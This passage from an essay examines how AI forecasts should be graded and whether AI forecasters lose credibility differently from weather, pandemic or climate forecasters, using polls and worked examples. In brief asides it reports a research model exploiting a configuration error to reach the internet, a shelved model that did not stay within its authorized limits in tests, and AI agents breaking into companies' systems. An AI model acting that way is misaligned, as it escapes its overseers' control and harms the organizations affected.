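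One of the group's recent errors shows how the condition should work. The group took METR's assessment of Anthropic to imply that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have historically. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. A slowdown can't excuse this miss, because it would have made the speedup smaller, and conditions about pauses excuse only forecasts that were too high. Whether this was a miss depends on METR's figures, which are very uncertain.

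Lifland and colleagues also hope their forecast won't come true, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies agree to pause early in 2027 and the superhuman researcher doesn't arrive, critics could quote the forecast the way others quoted the forecast of 510,000 deaths. In that case it should count as neither a hit nor a miss, though its predictions for the period before the pause could still be checked. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while its simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. If there is no pause and human researchers are still plainly in charge next autumn, the February estimate will look bad.

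Redwood Research set a usefully stricter test for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. The test is what AI is capable of by July 2027, even if regulation stops companies from using it for certain jobs. A law against replacing accountants would therefore not excuse the forecast if AI couldn't do accounting, though a law against large training runs might.

The AI Futures Project thinks a conditional forecast is more informative than a guess at how much slowdown there will be. It could publish both. If a forecaster gives some capability a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, her overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Graders could score her conditional forecast for whichever condition held, and also her forecast of a slowdown. Report 9 came close to this. It had a column for each policy but gave no probability that governments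 would choose it.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access for the models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer.

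The two pauses were deliberate slowdowns, so they should count, but for very little. Together they lasted about a month. If all work had stopped for that month and then resumed at the same speed, every later date would move by a month. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a month's progress comes to about 1.25 points. Even that allowance is generous, because other companies kept training and OpenAI's researchers could keep working on ideas. The new security measures might slow training for longer, which would justify a larger allowance if OpenAI or an outside evaluator could show it.

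So the September pause is a fair excuse for a forecast for the end of 2027 that comes true in January 2028, but not for one that comes true in 2029. It also cannot explain why events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, because the update that gave that estimate came out on 16 August.

Calls for a slowdown shouldn't excuse a failed forecast unless companies act on them. ETV Bharat notes that on 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, while METR was still assessing his company, Anthropic, and finding that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express, three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anyone who later blames a failed forecast on the industry's caution will need evidence of fewer or slower training runs.

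Forecasts are harder to grade when a company withholds a model. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. If a forecast is about what AI can do, the model should count from the date it had the predicted capability, even if it was never released. If the forecast is about public products or revenue, the model shouldn't count, because customers never got it. Many forecasts don't specify which kind they are.

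Whether graders count unreleased models affects the result. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz. If graders use only public models, every withheld release makes progress look slower and counts against people who expected rapid progress. If they take a company's word for what it has in private, the company can claim whatever suits it. Giving outside evaluators access is the obvious compromise, but it only partly solves the problem. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish only a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

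People who had warned that such a model would do harm if released can't count this as a correct forecast, since OpenAI didn't release it. They do have the test results, which are the same kind of evidence as a program crashing when an engineer set its clock to 2000. The crash proved that the program had a fault, but not how much damage the fault would have done.

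## Whether AI forecasts are held to a different standard

Critics of lockdowns quoted Imperial College's figure of 510,000 deaths without the condition attached to it, and newspapers quoted AI 2027's most likely year as if it were a promise. Both groups of forecasters had some reason to complain. But unfair treatment isn't a double standard if other forecasters get it too. The test is whether AI forecasters lose more credibility, or perhaps less, than forecasters of other catastrophes who make the same error on equally good grounds.

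### What would count as evidence

A simple comparison of trust after a miss can mislead. Take a listener who thinks a weather forecaster is 80% likely to be careful and an AI forecaster only 50% likely. Each of them gives some event a 20% chance, and both events happen. If events that careless forecasters put at 20% actually happen half the time, the listener should update by the same rule in both cases:

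$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{0.2}{0.5}.$$

| Forecaster | Chance of being careful, before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of being careful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 80% | 4 | 1.6 | 62% |
| AI | 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 29% |

The AI forecaster loses slightly more trust than the weather forecaster and ends up with less than half as much, even though the listener treated the two errors identically. The listener applies a double standard only if they multiply the odds by a smaller number for AI. Even that could be fair if careless forecasters miss more often in AI than in weather, so the claim of a double standard must specify equally good grounds.

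An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Everyone would read about the same forecaster, the same probability and the same outcome, but the topic would be AI for some people and a flood for others. If changes in trust on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, a study with 350 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Jenkins and Harris recruited more people than that for one of their flood experiments. Nobody seems to have published such a study, or any other that directly compares how much credibility the two kinds of forecaster lose after a miss.

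The closest substitute is a survey of scientists' general reputation. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale, where higher is better.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 0.18 |
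| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 0.65 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 0.64 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 0.66 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.90 | 0.05 |

Survey respondents thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. However, they rated the two groups almost the same on the two questions closest to how people think about errors. This is only weak evidence against a double standard, because no respondent saw a forecast fail, and respondents probably thought of "AI scientists" more as people who build AI than as people who predict it.

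### The cases side by side

| Case | How often anyone can check | Past events to count | Official duty to warn | Who could profit | How clear the event is | Penalty after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado warnings | Many times a year | Thousands | Yes | Hardly anyone | Clear | Some lost trust |
| L'Aquila reassurance | Rarely | A few large earthquakes | Yes | Hardly anyone | Clear | A criminal conviction |
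| Report 9 | Do-nothing case, never | Few similar pandemics | Government, with Imperial advising | Hardly anyone | Clear | Lasting criticism |
| Year-2000 problem | Once | None | Yes | Repair firms | Fairly clear | Embarrassment |
| Climate models | Every year | Long temperature records | Advisory bodies | Few directly | Clear once emissions are known | Criticism from sceptics |
| AI expert panels | Every few months | Short benchmark trends | No | Few directly | Clear for benchmarks | Almost none |
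| Bio Anchors | Inputs yearly, date not yet | None | No | Few directly | Vague | Date lost support |
| AI 2027 | Every few months | None | No | Authors gain attention | Partly clear | Mocking headlines |
| Hinton on radiologists | Once | Few | No | Few directly | Clear for jobs, vague for skill | Notoriety among doctors |
| AI company heads | At each deadline | None | No | Their companies | Often vague | A "miss" on scorecards |
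| Warnings of AI catastrophe | Rarely, as many have no date | None | No | Groups seeking donations, perhaps AI companies | Clear but often undated | Accusations of crying wolf |

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the Italian official who told L'Aquila there was no danger, received by far the heaviest penalty in the table. None of the AI forecasters faced anything comparable. But people died after his reassurance, so the difference may come from the harm and have nothing to do with AI.

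The table also shows that there is no single standard for other catastrophes. The penalties range from some lost trust to a criminal conviction, so there is no clear baseline for saying that AI forecasters are treated worse. Most of the AI cases also differ from tornado warnings in several ways at once, with few past events to count, vaguer targets and no official duty. Eleven cases can't show which of those differences matters, so each explanation needs its own evidence.

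### A long record softens a miss

A weather forecaster who was right 80 times out of 100 and an AI forecaster who was right four times out of five both have a success rate of 80%. After one more miss each, the weather forecaster's rate drops to 79% and the AI forecaster's to 67%. A fair listener who relied only on these records would lower their rating of the AI forecaster far more for the same mistake.

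People who forecast AGI are in a worse position, because until it arrives, the only forecasts anyone can score are those that named too early a date. Sarma and colleagues contrast the field with weather forecasting, where competing groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades. They think AGI forecasting is closer to early climate projection or pandemic modeling. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

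Forecasters without much of a record may also lose credibility when other people are wrong. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms forecasts can do, complained that "all forecasts get tarred with the same brush" when some are wrong. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 could easily be judged by Musk's claim about 2025, because few readers distinguish between the two.

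People don't seem to know weather forecasters' records, which weakens this explanation. Residents of the American Southeast rated their tornado warnings as fairly accurate, although most are false alarms. They might trust the warnings because the same agency's daily forecasts are usually right, or because they grew up with the warnings. In either case, the tornado record doesn't protect the forecasters, because a record that bad would hurt them if people judged them by it.

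### Who has the job of warning

When an official agency warns of a tornado, few people question its motives, because warning the public is its job. If the warning is a false alarm, people blame the agency and its policy more than the person on duty. No public body has that job for AI, although the British and American governments have institutes that test AI models. An AI researcher who warns the public does so voluntarily, so people are more likely to question her motives.

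An official role can also make a miss have much worse consequences for the forecaster, as it did for De Bernardinis. The pandemic may be a better guide to what would happen in AI, and in that case scientists lost trust despite their official standing. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that trust in scientists was still below its pre-pandemic level. It attributes this partly to scientists' mistaken statements about masks and vaccines, along with politics and misinformation.

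People might not trust an official AI forecaster much to begin with. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of them distrusted the government to regulate AI, and 59% distrusted companies on AI.

FRI's expert panels have no official duty, yet people have treated their misses as gently as any in the table. Like the National Weather Service's forecasts, the panels' forecasts were not made by any one person, which seems to explain the mild treatment better than duty does.

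### Who profits

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. Younger adults give similar answers about particular people. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. About 75% of them didn't trust Dario Amodei to handle AI responsibly, and about 70% didn't trust Sam Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least distrusted of the nine people on the list, at 65%.

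These questions were about responsibility, not about whether the forecasts are accurate or sincere. But some people, including some in the industry, suspect that the warnings are advertising. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because it was too powerful, Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too.

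Some people suspect that warnings about AI are marketing, even when they come from people who have left AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. He added that this wasn't a marketing ploy, but Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that some commentators didn't believe him. The suspicion seems excessive in his case, because it's hard to see what he would be marketing after he had just quit.

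It is more reasonable to hold company heads' forecasts to a different standard. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about when it will arrive, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent evidence for each other. The firms are risking a great deal of money on their beliefs, but they may also be spending because they fear a rival will get there first.

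Distrust of AI leaders doesn't seem to make Americans dismiss warnings about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% distrusted AI leaders and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. The two are compatible, since people have more reason to fear a dangerous technology if they think the people in charge of it are careless.

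Other industries have met the same suspicion, usually when they said their products were safe. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an opinion piece, compares AI with genetically modified food, which about 88% of surveyed scientists considered safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 27% by 2020. It also mentions vaccine sceptics who think drug companies put profits before safety. AI companies are unusual because they warn that their own product might be very dangerous, and much of the public agrees but still distrusts them.

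The profit motive explains why company heads start with low credibility, but it also suggests that each miss should hurt their credibility less than it would hurt that of a forecaster whom people had believed. A listener who thinks a company would announce the same optimistic date whatever it believed should ignore the date, so she learns little about the company's judgment when the company misses it. The mild reaction to Amodei's missed deadline for AI-written code is consistent with this.

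### What exactly they were right about

People can also disagree about a forecaster's record because they define AGI differently, and a different definition can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues say that even when the definition is fixed, the framing of the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years during 2025, and newspapers reported it as a retreat. Rewording a survey question could have moved the date several times as far without anybody changing their mind.

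People can change what counts as AGI after a forecast is made, which doesn't happen with tornado forecasts. This vagueness doesn't always hurt AI forecasters. A sceptic can say that the promised AGI hasn't arrived because the newest model can't do some particular job, and a company can use a looser definition to say that it has. Vague targets make the penalty for a miss unpredictable, and they probably favor whoever is more persuasive afterwards.

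Richard Hanania, a political commentator, distinguishes between two predictions the AI industry made, that AI would get much better very fast and that it would transform the world. He is responding to the common argument that the industry deserves belief because it has been right so often. He thinks the first prediction has clearly proved correct, which makes the second more puzzling to him. He asks "Where is the growth?" and where the job losses are.

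If rapid AI progress arrives as predicted, that is still some evidence for the second prediction, that it will transform the economy. Someone who gave rapid progress a 50% chance, and thought it would have a 40% chance of transforming the economy if it came, put the overall chance of transformation at 20%. Once the progress arrives, that chance rises to 40%. It should then fall with each year in which very capable AI changes little.

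How much a flat economy counts against a forecast depends on how long the changes were supposed to take. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may expect AI to improve quickly but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because of regulation, slow reorganization inside companies and political opposition. A flat economy in 2026 is consistent with their view, but it is more of a problem for people who promised both geniuses in a datacenter and early upheaval.

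Much of what looks like a double standard could come from readers checking different forecasts. A reader who checks AI forecasters on what the models can do finds that they were right, or even too cautious, while one who checks them on jobs and growth finds that they keep promising things that don't happen. These readers could both be applying the same standard fairly. Hinton's remark about radiologists had the same problem on a small scale, since he was more wrong about the jobs than about the scans.

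### Whether politics decides who is believed

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues have argued that people judge whether someone is an expert partly by whether that person's conclusion suits their own group. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that warning about a disputed issue changes how people see a scientist's politics and credibility. *The (im-)moral scientist?* cites evidence that people find a hypothesis less credible when it offends them morally.

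Until recently, partisan loyalty was a poor explanation for how people judged missed AI forecasts. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists in 2023, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale, while the gap for AI scientists was 0.28 points. If partisan loyalty determines how harshly people judge a missed forecast, it should have hurt climate forecasters far more than AI forecasters.

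Polls from autumn 2026 give mixed evidence on whether concern about AI differs by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. But a Politico poll reported by Interia found that Trump and Harris voters feared extinction about equally. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also write that worries about AI cross party lines.

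Political leaders don't divide neatly by party on AI either. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Steve Bannon, one of his best-known allies, has called for a slowdown, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. If Republican voters follow Trump, views of AI forecasters could split by party, as views of climate scientists do. Some voters might then want forecasters to have less say in policy. In surveys from the first winter of the pandemic, described in the University of Michigan's *Some people believe scientists threaten their group's power, values*, people who saw scientists as a threat to their group were more likely to want them kept out of policymaking.

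None of these polls tests the explanation directly. Republicans may worry less about AI without judging its forecasters unfairly. To show group bias, a survey would have to find that Republicans penalize a failed warning more than Democrats do, and that Democrats penalize a failed reassurance more. It would also have to cover groups other than political parties. Doctors resent Hinton most because he predicted their jobs would disappear, though they also had good professional reasons to think he was wrong.

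### Dread, novelty and science fiction

Slovic, who studied how news changes trust in a nuclear plant's managers, also studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. People tend to judge a hazard more severely if they dread it and if it is unfamiliar. AI seems to be both dreaded and unfamiliar.

Dread should make people more patient with warnings and less patient with reassurance. Under the cost-loss rule, a larger feared loss justifies more false alarms. Public opinion in 2026 is fairly consistent with this. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of respondents said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down.

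Kevin Roose charged in 2024 that AI safety advocates had cried wolf and that people were starting to discount them. But these figures suggest that most Americans were taking the warnings seriously by the autumn of 2026, so any credibility the advocates had lost was apparently recoverable. The polls came after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so they don't show that Roose was wrong at the time. People have also kept listening to anti-nuclear campaigners for decades, although the war they warned about hasn't happened.

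Novelty is a weaker explanation, because Americans have not become more relaxed about AI as it has become more familiar. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, almost back to the 40% of 2023. Walter and colleagues also found no improvement in views of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025.

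The October poll gives only weak support to the idea that people dismiss AI warnings because they sound like science fiction. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Dismissing warnings that sound like fiction would produce that order, but so would judging the risks sensibly, since AI had already hacked several organizations and almost everyone would consider extinction much less likely than either of the other two.

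A third of the country is also a lot of people to believe a claim that supposedly sounds absurd. In the Politico poll, 17% said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. They are far more alarmed than many of the people giving the warnings. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. If fiction makes anyone dismiss these claims, it is more likely to be politicians and rival experts than the general public.

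### The case that AI forecasters get off lightly

Several AI forecasters kept or gained influence after being wrong. Hinton won a Nobel Prize and briefed senators. Cotra, whose forecast of 2050 lost most of its support, now works at METR, which published the most closely watched assessment of AI progress in 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasts still get attention each time he revises them, and reporters still call Marcus for comment after his "pure fantasy" remark.

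This list supports only limited conclusions because it includes only people who are still famous. A forecaster who lost everyone's trust after a miss in 2018 would probably no longer be quoted, and so wouldn't be on it. People can also be influential without being credible. Amodei has influence because he runs Anthropic, whatever young Americans think of him. Most of the public already wanted a slowdown when he called for one in September 2026, so their agreement doesn't show that they trusted him.

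Experts who expected too little may also be treated gently because many people made the same mistake and are in a poor position to mock them. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to the spring edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This would also explain why company heads, who mostly erred by promising too much too soon, are mocked more than the expert panels.

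Comparisons with other fields can support either side. Some suggest leniency towards AI. Epidemic modelers at Imperial College faced years of criticism for a projection that depended on a condition that was never met, while Amodei missed a deadline he had chosen himself and got a headline saying that AI now wrote 90% of his company's code. But AI forecasts also seem to get more scrutiny in some cases. Kokotajlo made international news by moving his median forecast a couple of years, while hardly anyone noticed the forecasters who had wildly overestimated carbon capture.

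The errors in each pair are unequal. The Imperial number informed a decision to close a country's schools, while Amodei's remark about code had no such effect. Kokotajlo's forecast was about the possible end of humanity, while the carbon forecast was one item in a long list. How much a forecast mattered to people and how many of them had heard it seem to affect their reaction at least as much as its subject or the size of the error.
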